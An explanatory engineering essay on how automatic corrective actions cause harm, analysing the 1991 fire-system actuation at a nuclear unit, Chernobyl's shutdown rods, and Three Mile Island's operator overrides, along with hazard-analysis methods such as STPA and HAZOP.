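# Side effects of automatic corrective actions in complex systems and how to model them before deployment

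## How an automatic correction can cause harm

An automatic corrective action is a change that a system makes to itself, without waiting for a person, because it has detected a fault or a dangerous condition. For example, a reactor shuts itself down when a reading goes outside its limits, a cloud service replaces a server that has stopped responding, or an AI agent restores the previous version of a program that has started crashing. Such an action usually also has side effects, which are its consequences other than the correction. Some side effects create a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm if surrounding conditions are unfavourable. Engineers have several methods for finding hazards before a system goes into service, most of which were developed in the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries.

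### A fire system that started a reactor's emergency equipment

On 30 December 1991, a nuclear power unit was running at full power when the fire-extinguishing system in one room started unnecessarily. Water ran into the room below and onto the panels of the Engineered Safety Feature Actuation System, which automatically starts the reactor's emergency equipment. The unit had three duplicate sets of this equipment, called "trains", so that if one failed the others could still do its job. The wet panels belonged to train 1, which then started.

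The Laka Foundation's *Unit shutdown as a result of spurious operation*, an entry in a Dutch archive of nuclear events, describes what happened next. Emergency loads came on one after another, and valves opened on the line that sprays water into the containment building. Operators stopped the spray pump by hand. An alarm then showed that a relief valve on a steam generator was open. An attempt to close it failed, after which one of the main coolant pumps tripped and power fell to 67%. Water on the cabinets also tripped the emergency diesel generator, and essential equipment lost its electrical supply. The operators then shut the reactor down with the emergency button.

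Assessors placed the event at level 2 on the international scale, which runs from 0 to 7. The Laka Foundation's *INES 2* describes level 2 for safety equipment as significant failures with no actual consequences. The assessors had grounds for level 3 because staff had been late in testing the two dry trains, on which the plant now depended.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes any automatic system as a control loop. A sensor measures the controlled process, which may be a reactor, a chemical unit or a computer service. A controller compares the measurement with its process model, which is what it assumes about the current state of the process, and chooses an action. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump, carries out the action, and the sensor measures the result. The loop can fail at any of these points. The process model is an especially weak point because a controller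 with a wrong model can follow its rules exactly and still cause harm.

The plant had at least two such loops. In the fire loop, a detector monitored a room and a valve released water into it. In the reactor loop, instruments monitored the reactor, and a controller made up of actuation panels could activate pumps, valves and diesels. The loops were not connected by design, but water from the fire loop fell on the reactor loop's controller, which then issued commands for an emergency that did not exist.

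### Five routes to harm

None of this was new in 1991. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already sent American plants *Actuation of Fire Suppression System Causing Inoperability of Safety-Related Equipment* (1983), a list of cases in which fire systems had disabled safety equipment. Those cases illustrate most of the five ways a correction can cause harm.

An automatic action may start when nothing needs correcting, which engineers call spurious actuation. At the Dresden plant in November 1981, heat and humidity from steam leaks set off smoke detectors in the room of an emergency cooling system, and the sprinklers disabled the cooling system. Making the detectors less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also make them more likely to miss a real fire. Engineers call such a miss a failure on demand, because the action fails to start when it is needed.

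An automatic correction can also cause harm when it is needed but the system is in a state that the designers did not analyse. For example, a lift may be designed to return to the ground floor and open its doors whenever the fire alarm sounds. The ground floor is its safe state, the condition a system moves into when something goes wrong, but it is not safe if the fire is there. The best-known case is the emergency shutdown at Chernobyl in 1986, which initially raised the reactor's power. In a smaller case, at North Anna in July 1981, a transformer burst and its oil caught fire. The drainage pit was large enough for the transformer's 9,300 gallons of oil, but deluge systems and hoses delivered some 220,000 gallons of water in about an hour and a half. The pit overflowed, and burning oil floated out of it.

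A correction can also fix the problem it targets but damage something else. In January 1982, a pump motor overheated at the Oyster Creek plant and set off the sprinklers, as their designers had intended. The water damaged nearby safety equipment.

An automatic correction can also cause harm by stopping, resetting or resuming at the wrong moment. An electric heater covered by a fallen curtain overheats and cuts out, then cools, resets itself and comes back on while still covered. At Grand Gulf in July 1982, an intermittent electrical fault made a fire system repeatedly discharge carbon dioxide into a closed room. One discharge might have been harmless, but the repeated discharges raised the pressure until it forced open a locked door.

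Finally, an automatic action changes how people behave. For example, a driver whose car brakes automatically for pedestrians may start reading messages in town traffic. In nuclear control rooms, this problem is clearest when control passes between the automation and the operator. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa et al., 2025) identifies problems with this handover in both directions: operators may trust the automation too much or too little, take over before they understand the state of the plant, or leave the takeover unfinished. The paper cites a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, where an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod let the power climb too high within about 40 seconds.

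A single automatic correction can cause harm in several ways at once. In December 1991, the fire system activated unnecessarily and damaged something unrelated to its target.

### Why tests of single components miss most of this

A test of the 1991 sprinkler would have checked that it released water, and a test of the actuation panels would have checked that they started the pumps. Both could have passed without anyone checking what happens when the ceiling gets wet.

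Leveson and Thomas set out the assumptions behind dividing a system into parts, examining each part alone and combining the results. The combined result is correct only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, are not in feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be studied two at a time. These assumptions are close enough to true for much electromechanical equipment. A corrective action makes all of them less likely to hold, because it is meant to intervene in other parts of the system and does so when those parts are already in an unusual condition.

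An automatic correction can cause an accident even when nothing breaks. A car-hire company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled them in mid-crossing, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its software had to switch off the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown, but those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was known, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

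Component tests catch some failures on demand and detectors that go off because they are defective, but defective parts explain few of the spurious actuations in American nuclear plants. NRC staff reviewed the years 1979 to 1982 for *Effects of Fire Protection System Actuation on Safety-Related Equipment* and found 30 occasions when a fire system released water or gas or its circuits isolated a safety system. One was due to a fire, and 24 came from mistakes people made during maintenance or testing, on the fire system or on equipment near its detectors.

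### Do safety devices make a system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the parts of some systems affect one another in ways nobody can foresee, and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they arise from the character of the system and will recur even in well-run plants. On this view, safety devices cannot eliminate these accidents, since each device is another part with its own connections. Perrow's later book, *Normal Accidents*, added that typical precautions may create new categories of accident.

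The builders of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan installed a piece of zirconium inside it as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) retell the case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They accept Perrow's point that redundant devices add complexity and encourage people to take risks, but reject the conclusion that accidents are therefore inevitable. They object that Perrow considered only one way to make a system safer, which was to add equipment. An engineer can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling between parts or remove unnecessary complexity, and none of these adds a device that can malfunction. This is a good reply, though it helps less with an existing plant whose owners can only add to it.

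The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2017) drew a similar idea from outage reports in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*. He proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor incident or the unexpected behaviour of a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability. He cited three outages at Amazon's cloud business. The 2012 outage involved a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of storage servers. In 2015, healthy servers took themselves out of service under a protocol that was presumably there for fault tolerance. The 2017 outage began with a manual intervention, so only the first two concern automatic parts. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that repair software. He predicts that they will fix many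 faults, but will one day make a hard one worse before any person steps in.

Hochstein called his claim a conjecture, and three chosen examples cannot establish what "most" incidents involve. Even if it is true, the reliability subsystems may still do more good than harm. In an invented example, a service would suffer 100 serious outages in ten years without automatic recovery. Recovery prevents 96 of them but causes 6 of its own, leaving 10 outages, at least 6 of which involve the recovery system. An investigator who reads only the outage reports would think the recovery system dangerous, even though it cut outages by 90%, because prevented outages leave no reports. Perrow conceded that safety systems help to prevent accidents, and that most things that go wrong in a plant do not matter because the redundancies are plentiful.

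The American fire-system figures give a rough estimate of the size of the problem. Of the 30 actuations, 18 affected a safety system, but 16 of these reached only one train and left its duplicate available. The worst case was at Surry, where more than 4,000 gallons of fire water leaked into the fuel tank that served both emergency diesels. NRC staff treated this as one loss of all emergency diesel power in 300 reactor-years (about 75 reactors over four years) and assumed that a plant would be vulnerable for 4.5 days each time. On these figures, the diesels are unavailable for an extra 1/300 × 4.5/365 of the time, or about 4 parts in 100,000. The staff added this to the accident sequences in which a reactor needs its diesels and did the same for the high-pressure cooling pumps. The estimated frequency of core melts rose by 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about one extra core melt in three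 million reactor-years.

The risk looks small, but the calculation treats the fire system's mistake and the reactor's need for emergency equipment as independent events, a weakness the staff noted. Woods (1993) reported in *Regulatory Analysis for the Resolution of Generic Issue 57* that 37% of fire-system actuations damaged some equipment and that 20% upset the plant enough to trip the reactor. A single actuation can therefore make a safety system necessary and disable it in the same few minutes. The 1991 event came close to this because it forced a shutdown and left a diesel generator unavailable. Woods concluded that changes at some plants could reduce risk significantly, but that only plant-specific studies could identify them. The NRC closed the issue without new requirements.

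### Four methods of analysis

Four families of method are in common use for such studies, and each starts from its own question.

- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) takes each section of a process and asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow, pressure or temperature were higher, lower, absent or reversed.
- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) asks of each component how it can fail and what the failure would do to the rest of the system.
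- Fault trees ask which combinations of failures could produce a given accident, and event trees ask what could follow from a given first event as each protection works or fails.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) asks of each control action when it would lead to a hazard if a controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it, or applied it for too long or too short a time.

STPA is attractive for analyzing corrective actions because it covers actions that work perfectly but should not have happened. Leveson, who developed the method, reports that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more. Its diagrams show commands and feedback but, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, not usually physical proximity. An analyst could draw both loops of the 1991 plant correctly and never learn that the panels stood underneath the sprinklers. In 1983 the NRC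 had recommended a much cruder way to find such problems, which was to walk through the building and look. Fire water had reached equipment through cracks in concrete floors, unsealed joints, and the openings around pipes and cables. Engineers on foot could have found many of these places, then sealed conduit ends and put shields over the equipment.

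## An emergency shutdown that first raised the power: Chernobyl, 1986

The fault in Chernobyl's emergency shutdown system lay in how its rods and the reactor core affected each other, so no inspection on foot could have found it. At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, at the end of a turbine test, an operator at Unit 4 pressed the shutdown button. The system then automatically drove rods down into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Three seconds later, alarms registered that the power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds after that, a pressure signal showed that at least one fuel channel had burst. The operator chose when to start the shutdown, but an automatic signal would have moved the same rods in the same way.

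The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Atomic Energy Agency advisory group that wrote it. It revises the group's first report, INSAG-1, which relied on what Soviet officials told the group in 1986. The annexes to INSAG-7 contain two Soviet reports from 1991, one by a commission under N. A. Shteynberg for the state safety regulator and one by a working group drawn largely from the institutes responsible for the reactor.

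### Rods, water and steam

A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. Reactivity measures how far this reaction is from holding steady. Power stays constant when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive, and falls when it is negative. Engineers often give reactivity in multiples of β, the small share of neutrons that appear with a delay after an atom splits. Between zero and 1β, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, so power rises slowly enough to control. Above 1β, power can multiply many times within a second.

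Operators lower reactivity by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, the cooling water also absorbed neutrons, while blocks of graphite kept the chain reaction going. Anything that replaced water and absorbed less therefore raised reactivity. Steam did this, so the reactor had a positive void coefficient ("voids" are steam bubbles). More power boiled more water, leaving less to absorb neutrons, and the power rose again. According to Soviet calculations, turning all the water to steam would change reactivity by about +5β.

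Each control rod had a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below its absorber. The displacer kept water out of the channel when the absorber was raised. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its absorber sat just above the 7-metre-high core and the displacer hung in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

The last factor was xenon, a reaction product that absorbs neutrons and builds up for hours after a reactor reduces power. Operators began lowering the power on 25 April, but the regional grid controller needed electricity and had them hold the reactor at half power for about nine hours longer than planned. Just after midnight the power fell unexpectedly to about 30 MW, and the operators brought it back to 200 MW, about 6% of full power. They kept withdrawing control rods to make up for the xenon. By the time of the test, the absorber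 left in the core was equivalent to only about 8 fully inserted rods out of 211, although the operating rules required a shutdown at 15. The xenon was also most concentrated in the middle of the core, so the upper and lower halves were running almost as separate reactors.

### What the rods did on the way down

The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second. As they started, the absorbers entered the top of the core and lowered reactivity there, while the graphite began displacing the 1.25 metres of water at the bottom and raised reactivity there. The graphite took about three seconds to displace the water. The absorbers had to travel 5.75 metres to reach the same bottom layer, which took about 14 seconds, and full insertion took 18. So for about ten seconds, the bottom of each channel held graphite instead of water and had no absorber.

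Power in the lower half rose, the water there boiled, and the void effect became the main cause of the rise in power. Fuel overheated and broke up, channels burst, and the pressure partly lifted the structure above the reactor, which jammed the rods about halfway down.

A single rod would have made little difference. The danger came from many rods starting at the top together, and so depended on how many the operators had withdrawn. Shteynberg's commission cited calculations, made after the accident, of what a shutdown did from three starting points:

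| Absorber left in the core, in full rods | Effect of pressing the button |
|---|---|
| About 30 | A strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 | A reduction of less than 1β over the first six seconds |
| 7 | An increase in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

At 30 rods, a test of the shutdown system would have shown it working well. Even the legal minimum of 15 left it weak.

### How a net reduction can hide a local increase

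An engineer who models the core with a single value for reactivity can miss this effect. In an invented example, much simpler than a real core, the upper and lower halves each produce 100 MW and do not influence each other. Once the rods start to move, the upper half loses 50% of its power each second while the lower half gains 40%. The average of the two rates is a loss of 5% per second, so a model with a single value predicts a slow, safe decline.

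| Seconds | Upper half (MW) | Lower half (MW) | True total (MW) | Single-value model (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 140 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 25 | 196 | 221 | 181 |
| 3 | 13 | 274 | 287 | 171 |
| 5 | 3 | 538 | 541 | 155 |

After one second, the two calculations agree and the shutdown seems to be working. After five seconds, the true total is more than three times the prediction, because power in the shrinking half is soon close to zero and its decline can no longer offset the growth in the other half. If neutrons passed freely between the halves, power in both would rise and fall together and the single-value model would be adequate. The example also leaves out steam, which at Chernobyl made power in the lower half rise faster as it increased.

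The real reactor's power recorder showed the same pattern, a small dip and then a rise. Soviet institutes later built three detailed computer models, and in all three, reactivity fell during the first second and then rose as the power shifted to the bottom of the core.

### The warning from Ignalina

Physicists had measured this effect in late 1983 while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and again while starting up Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, warned in a letter that a shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity. It also wrote, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations." Its proposals included redesigning the rods, analysing accidents using the rods' measured behaviour, and limiting the number of fully withdrawn rods in the meantime.

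The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said design changes would follow, but did not make them. A February 1984 letter recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. No plant added this to its operating rules. According to the IAEA advisers, people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

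Even the recommended limit might not have been enough. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a core could comply with it while holding absorber equivalent to only 3 to 5 rods, less than Unit 4 had on the night of the accident. The designers had proposed the limit without checking the shutdown from the worst starting state it allowed.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the turbine test and was in the control room that night, also described earlier signs from ordinary operation in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* in 1995. After some shutdowns, operators had seen alarms for high and fast-rising power. Nobody could explain the alarms, and the slower instrument that recorded the power showed no surge, so the staff took them to be false. Dyatlov believed real surges caused by the rods had set them off.

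The operators knew that they had to keep some absorber in the core, but thought that its purpose was to let them even out the power. Nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. They could not easily check the margin, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took several minutes per result. In an earlier article for NEI (1991), Dyatlov accepted that the staff had made a mistake in letting the margin fall below 15. But the rule they broke required them to shut the reactor down, which by then was dangerous.

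### What engineers changed afterwards

As a quick first remedy, engineers reset the upper stops so that the ordinary rods always stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. In that position the graphite has already pushed out nearly all the water below it, so moving the rod further down can add little reactivity. They also doubled the minimum amount of absorber in the core, from 15 rods' worth to 30.

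Engineers then installed new rods with longer absorbers and no column of water at the bottom. Full insertion now took 12 seconds instead of 18. A separate set of 24 fast rods could enter the core in under 2.5 seconds and reduce reactivity by more than 2β. Engineers also installed 80 to 90 fixed absorbers and began switching to more enriched fuel, which reduced the effect of steam on reactivity from about 5β to about 1β.

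Dyatlov was unimpressed by the larger margin. The fixed absorbers took up channels that would otherwise hold fuel, so there was no room for more of them, and he thought the plants were using movable rods to make up the shortfall. His complaint is fair because an operator can withdraw a movable rod. The new rods and the reset stops are more reliable protection because they do not depend on anyone monitoring the margin.

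### Did the shutdown start the surge?

Investigators still disagreed in the 1990s about what set off the explosion. The test was meant to show whether a turbine, spinning down after its steam was cut off, could power pumps long enough to bridge a gap in the electricity supply. Four of the eight main coolant pumps were running on the turbine's fading output. According to the 1986 account, the slowing pumps let more water boil, the void effect raised the power, and the operators had made this possible by breaking rules. That account did not mention that the rods could add reactivity.

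INSAG-7 shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design but did not settle what triggered the accident. It judged that the falling coolant flow had probably added some reactivity and that the control rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". It also said that it did not really matter whether the rods were the final step, because they could have been.

Dyatlov objected strongly to this in the 1995 NEI article. He wrote that the flow fell by only about 10% in the 36 seconds before the operators pressed the button, and that the automatic controller compensated for the drop. He also wrote that water was boiling near the top of the core, not at the bottom as INSAG-7 stated. In his account, the operators were calm and pressed the button because the test was over. He argued that the shutdown caused the surge rather than adding to one already under way, and would have caused it even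 if they had cancelled the test.

Dyatlov, who had gone to prison over the accident, had a strong motive to blame the designers, but Shteynberg's commission agreed with him about the order of events. It found nothing in the records from before the button was pressed that required anyone to intervene, and the first high-power alarms came three seconds afterwards. A later study of the pumps found that they had kept delivering water until the surge.

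Whether the rods alone could have destroyed the reactor is harder to establish. The institute that designed the reactor, which also had an interest in the answer, calculated that the local surges were too small to damage the fuel and that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps or boiling at the core inlet. Another group found that the rods were enough. The three detailed models mentioned above multiplied the power by 3.5, about 9 and about 80, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. Dyatlov replied that the plant's computer recorded events only to the nearest second, so the true interval could have been almost four. This narrows the gap between the models and the alarms but does not explain why the models differ so widely. One reason is that small errors in the starting conditions greatly affect the results. In one study, varying the initial distribution of power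 by up to 20% changed the number of fuel assemblies reaching a critical temperature from 5 to 40.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that the shutdown triggered the accident and steam then caused most of the damage. The pumps still matter to the choice of remedy because new rods alone would not have protected the reactor from a serious loss of coolant flow, which both sides agreed could have destroyed it even if the rods had played no part.

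The dispute also shows how easily investigators can assume that a shutdown helps. The operators had disabled a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when the last turbine stopped. INSAG-1 stated that this signal "would have saved the reactor". INSAG-7 withdrew the claim because the signal would have inserted the same rods into the same core and might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier.

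### Simulating the action from every state the plant can reach

The RBMK's designers had analysed the emergency rods in a few situations, such as water boiling away in a cold reactor and some of the rods getting stuck. Shteynberg's commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, although the rules did not forbid running the reactor there. A better analysis would follow the shutdown second by second from every state the plant can reach.

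The analyst first lists everything that changes the effect of the action. For these rods, that includes the power, the position of each rod, the distribution of xenon, the flow and temperature of the water, and the age of the fuel. The analyst then finds which combinations can occur. These must include states that the rules forbid but no device prevents, such as a core with 8 rods' worth of absorber, and states that other automatic actions produce. For example, the RBMK could automatically reduce its power to 200–300 MW in response to certain faults. The commission described a reactor at full power with 26 rods' worth of absorber, the least that the rules allowed without the chief engineer's permission. About an hour after such a reduction, xenon could have brought that margin below 15 rods without any mistake by the operators, and any further shutdown could have repeated the accident.

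Each simulation then has to record the worst value anywhere in the core at every moment. Dyatlov criticized the designers for considering only the cases where the rods were fully out or fully in. The figures looked acceptable in both positions, but the increase occurred between them.

Simulating every combination soon takes a lot of computing time. Five variables with five values each give 3,125 simulations, and a xenon distribution is far too complicated to describe with one of five values. Working backwards is often much faster. An engineer who knows about the graphite can ask which starting state would make it do the most harm, and arrive at a core with nearly all the rods at the top, a lower half running almost independently, and water close to boiling. The engineer then has to check whether the plant can reach that state. This method only finds dangers whose mechanism somebody already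 suspects, whereas a broad search can also find unexpected ones.

Either search works only if the model includes the relevant physics. Three-dimensional models that could simulate this reactor's behavior over time became available only shortly before the accident, and running a single-value model from thousands of starting states could have missed the problem. Even the later models gave different sizes for the surge, but they all showed that the rods would raise reactivity, which is reason enough to reject a shutdown system. Measurements can partly make up for an inadequate model. The physicists at Ignalina found the effect by testing a real core.

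When a search finds a dangerous state, engineers can make the action safe in that state or prevent the plant from entering it. An automatic shutdown at a low margin would prevent entry only if it triggered well before the margin fell to the level at which the shutdown itself did harm. The old shutdown system was already weak at a margin of 15 rods.

The Soviet working group applied part of this method to the repairs. It reran its three models with the modified reactor, using the starting states it had already analysed, and in each case the shutdown was fast enough. This was a sensible test of the new design, but it covered only states that the investigators already knew to be dangerous.

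## Automatic actions and the operators who overrode them: Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose water. Emergency pumps started automatically two minutes later and could have replaced the lost water, but the operators believed the reactor held too much water and reduced the flow. About half of the fuel melted, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

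### The first two hours

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a second supply of water to drive the turbine. At about 4 a.m. the pumps delivering that second supply stopped, and so did the turbine. Emergency feedwater pumps started within a second, but somebody had left valves closed on both of their lines. The steam generators soon began to boil dry, while the water in the reactor grew hotter and its pressure rose.

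The times below come from the preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, and from the fuller account in Rogovin and Frampton's *Three Mile Island*, written for the NRC's special inquiry.

| Time after the turbine stopped | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opens at 2,255 psi | Automatic |
| 8 seconds | Control rods shut the reactor down | Automatic |
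| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close at 2,205 psi but sticks open | Fault |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts at 1,600 psi | Automatic |
| 4½ minutes | One injection pump stops | Operator |
| 7½ minutes | A pump starts to empty the sump in the containment building | Automatic |
| 8 minutes | Emergency feedwater reaches the steam generators | Operator |
| 10½ minutes | A second injection pump stops for about a minute | Operator |
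| 1¼ to 1⅔ hours | The main coolant pumps stop | Operator |
| 1¾ to 2 hours | The core begins to overheat | Loss of water |
| 2.3 hours | A backup valve closes and stops the leak | Operator |

The relief valve should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open. Its indicator light showed the command to close, not the valve's actual position, so the operators thought it was closed. The temperature of the outlet pipe and the gauges on the tank that collected the discharge were better evidence. But the relief or safety valves had been leaking before the accident, so the operators expected a warm pipe, and the tank's gauges were behind the main control panels. More than 100 alarms a minute were arriving, and the alarm printer could print only 15 lines a minute.

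Rogovin and Frampton estimate that up to 20 pounds of steam and water left through the valve each second, equivalent to about 145 gallons of cold water a minute. The two injection pumps together could deliver 850 to 1,000 gallons a minute, several times the loss. The operators bypassed the automatic control and reduced this flow. They also fully opened the letdown line, which drains water from the reactor for cleaning, so the reactor was losing water by two routes.

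### Why the level rose while water was escaping

The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the reactor's pipework. It holds water with steam above it, and heaters and sprays adjust the steam to control the pressure. In normal operation the rest of the system is full of liquid, so the level in the pressurizer shows how much water the system holds.

If water fills the pressurizer completely, which operators call "going solid", no cushion is left, and a small rise in temperature can push the pressure high enough to open the safety valves, which often leak afterwards. Instructors had trained the operators to prevent this, and the plant's procedures required them to reduce the flow of water as soon as the pressurizer regained a normal level, so the override followed procedure. Those procedures suited an ordinary shutdown, in which the water shrinks as it cools and operators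 add more to compensate, but not a leak at the top of the pressurizer.

The pressurizer level was about 224 inches before the accident. It fell to 158 inches in the first minute, then rose past the gauge's 400-inch maximum within about six minutes. Anderson (1986), in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, attributes the rise to several causes. The steam generators were drying out, so the reactor's water heated up and expanded. The relief valve kept lowering the pressure until, about two minutes in, water at the top of the reactor vessel started to boil. The growing steam bubble pushed liquid out of the vessel and into the pressurizer. Injection added more water.

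An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the reactor and its pipes hold 90 cubic metres of water and the pressurizer holds 5 of a possible 10. A leak removes 3 cubic metres, leaving 92. Steam then forms in the reactor and takes up 8 cubic metres, so the reactor and pipes have room for only 82 cubic metres of water. The other 10 must be in the pressurizer, which is now full. The gauge has gone from half to full while the system has lost 3% of its water.

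After the accident, some investigators argued that the gauge must have been wrong. They suggested that hydrogen bubbling out of the water, boiling, a pressure surge or heat had damaged the instruments. Anderson found that none of these could explain the readings. Three separate transmitters had agreed closely at 43 minutes and again at 433 minutes, and a scaled-down experimental plant and a computer model reproduced the rise. Anderson concluded that the gauge had been correct to within about 4% of its range.

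The operators' process model was wrong because they took the pressurizer's water level as a measure of all the water in the system, which it no longer was after boiling began. A better gauge would therefore not have helped. The level stayed high even as the core dried out, because the pipe below the pressurizer dips before it joins the reactor's pipework, and water could not easily drain back. Computer calculations cited by Anderson indicate that the core would have stayed covered for as much as an hour longer if the pressurizer had been drained.

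### How water got out of the containment building

The containment building is meant to hold in whatever escapes from the reactor. At Three Mile Island, a series of automatic devices moved water out of it. The reactor's stuck relief valve sent water to a drain tank. When pressure in the tank rose, the tank's relief valve released water onto the building floor, where it ran to the sump. After 15 minutes, a disk on the tank burst as designed and released much more. As the sump filled, one pump and later a second switched on and moved water out of the building. Apart from the stuck valve, each device corrected an excess of pressure or water in one place by passing it to the next.

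The pump's control responded only to the depth of water in the sump, which was enough for ordinary drips and leaks. The staff believed that the pumps were sending the water to a waste tank, but Rogovin and Frampton found that the pumps were probably connected to another tank in the neighbouring auxiliary building. That tank was nearly full and also had a broken disk, and any overflow from it ran into the auxiliary building's sump.

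The pipes through the containment wall had valves that could close them, but starting injection did not trigger those valves. At this plant they closed only when the building's pressure had risen by 4 psi, which took nearly four hours. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* (1980), which summarises the findings of a presidential commission under John Kemeny, traces this partly to regulation. In 1975 the NRC began requiring containments to close when any two of three signs appeared: rising pressure, rising radiation, or the start of emergency cooling. It did not apply this rule to plants that already had construction permits, including Three Mile Island.

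The timing makes it doubtful that the sump pumps caused the main release, although the NRC blamed them for it in its bulletin. The NRC reported that the pumps had moved "highly radioactive water" to the auxiliary building, where gas came out of the water and escaped through the ventilation. But an auxiliary operator noticed the pumps about half an hour into the accident and shut them off on orders from the control room. By the NRC's chronology, the core did not begin to overheat until more than an hour later. There was a radiation alarm at 19 minutes, but Rogovin and Frampton think the likely cause was a slightly radioactive deposit shaken loose from the outside of a fuel rod.

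The Kemeny commission described a different route, through the pipes that carried reactor coolant to the auxiliary building. Operators could reopen these pipes even after the containment had closed. They did so, and some of the pipes leaked radioactive water. Rogovin and Frampton also describe gas from the letdown water escaping through a leaky vent system two days after the accident. Most of the gas therefore probably left through the coolant system rather than the sump. If the fuel had failed in the first half hour, however, the sump pumps would have carried far more dangerous water out of the containment.

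An analyst could have found this hazard by listing every automatic action that moves liquid or gas out of the containment and asking what each would do if the reactor were leaking. After the accident, the NRC ordered plant owners to make almost exactly this list. For each system, they had to state whether high radiation would block the transfer and whether the containment signal would stop it. They also had to ensure that resetting the safety equipment's instruments could not set off an unwanted transfer. The NRC also required the start of injection to close every line that could be closed without weakening core cooling. It made this exception because some lines serve equipment that the reactor needs, and closing them can cause harm.

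### Operators accustomed to needless injections

The NRC's *Issue 8*, part of its catalogue of generic safety questions, uses plant reports from 1969 to October 1980 to show that emergency injection often started without need at American plants. This was particularly true of plants built by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of the Three Mile Island reactor. Westinghouse designs had more signals that could start injection, which may explain their high rate. At Babcock & Wilcox plants, operators often turned on injection pumps after a shutdown to restore the pressurizer level, though later work showed that they did not need to.

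Operators had good reason to end a needless injection quickly, because the injected water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, and staff have to remove it before they can restart the reactor. Operators usually checked other instruments and stopped the pumps within 1 to 8 minutes. The NRC was concerned that repeatedly stopping needless injections might lead them to stop one that the core needed. If only one injection in fifty is needed, for example, an operator who always stops early is right 49 times out of 50 and gets little practice at recognising the exception.

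Two events after the accident suggested that new instructions had not removed the problem. The NRC had required every plant to adopt specific conditions for stopping injection. Yet at Surry 2 on 26 August 1980 and at H. B. Robinson on 29 January 1981, injection ended in less than two minutes, which seemed too short for a thorough check. At Robinson, the conditions were in the emergency procedure for a loss of coolant, which operators opened only after deciding that the injection was not spurious. That was the most important decision, but there was no written test for it, so operators relied on experience.

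Neither event shows an operator stopping an injection that the reactor needed, and *Issue 8* treats conditioning as a possibility that is hard to quantify. There is also no good evidence that conditioning caused the 1979 accident. The operators' fear of a full pressurizer and their written procedures are enough to explain what they did.

The NRC suggested a diagnostic test for needless injections and a recovery procedure that would leave the automatic system able to start again. It also pointed to changes that would make false starts rarer, such as the Beaver Valley 1 owner's proposal to replace several steam-pressure and steam-flow signals with a single low-steam-pressure signal. This addresses the cause of the habit, but the system must still detect every real emergency with fewer signals. The NRC then closed the issue because its wider work on emergency procedures covered the same concern.

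### The rule against overriding

In April 1979, the NRC told plant owners to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. Operators could stop an injection triggered by low pressure in only two cases. In the first, the low-pressure pumps, which take over once the reactor has lost most of its pressure, had been running steadily for 20 minutes. In the second, injection had run for 20 minutes and the water throughout the reactor's pipes was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. If that margin later disappeared, injection had to resume.

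The temperature condition is a much better test than the pressurizer level because it shows directly whether the water is about to boil. An operator applying the rule at Three Mile Island would have left the pumps running. About six minutes into the accident, the pressure was down to 1,350 psi and the water, at 584°F, was starting to boil, so the margin was zero. It was still zero between 20 and 60 minutes. The NRC also told operators not to rely on the level alone.

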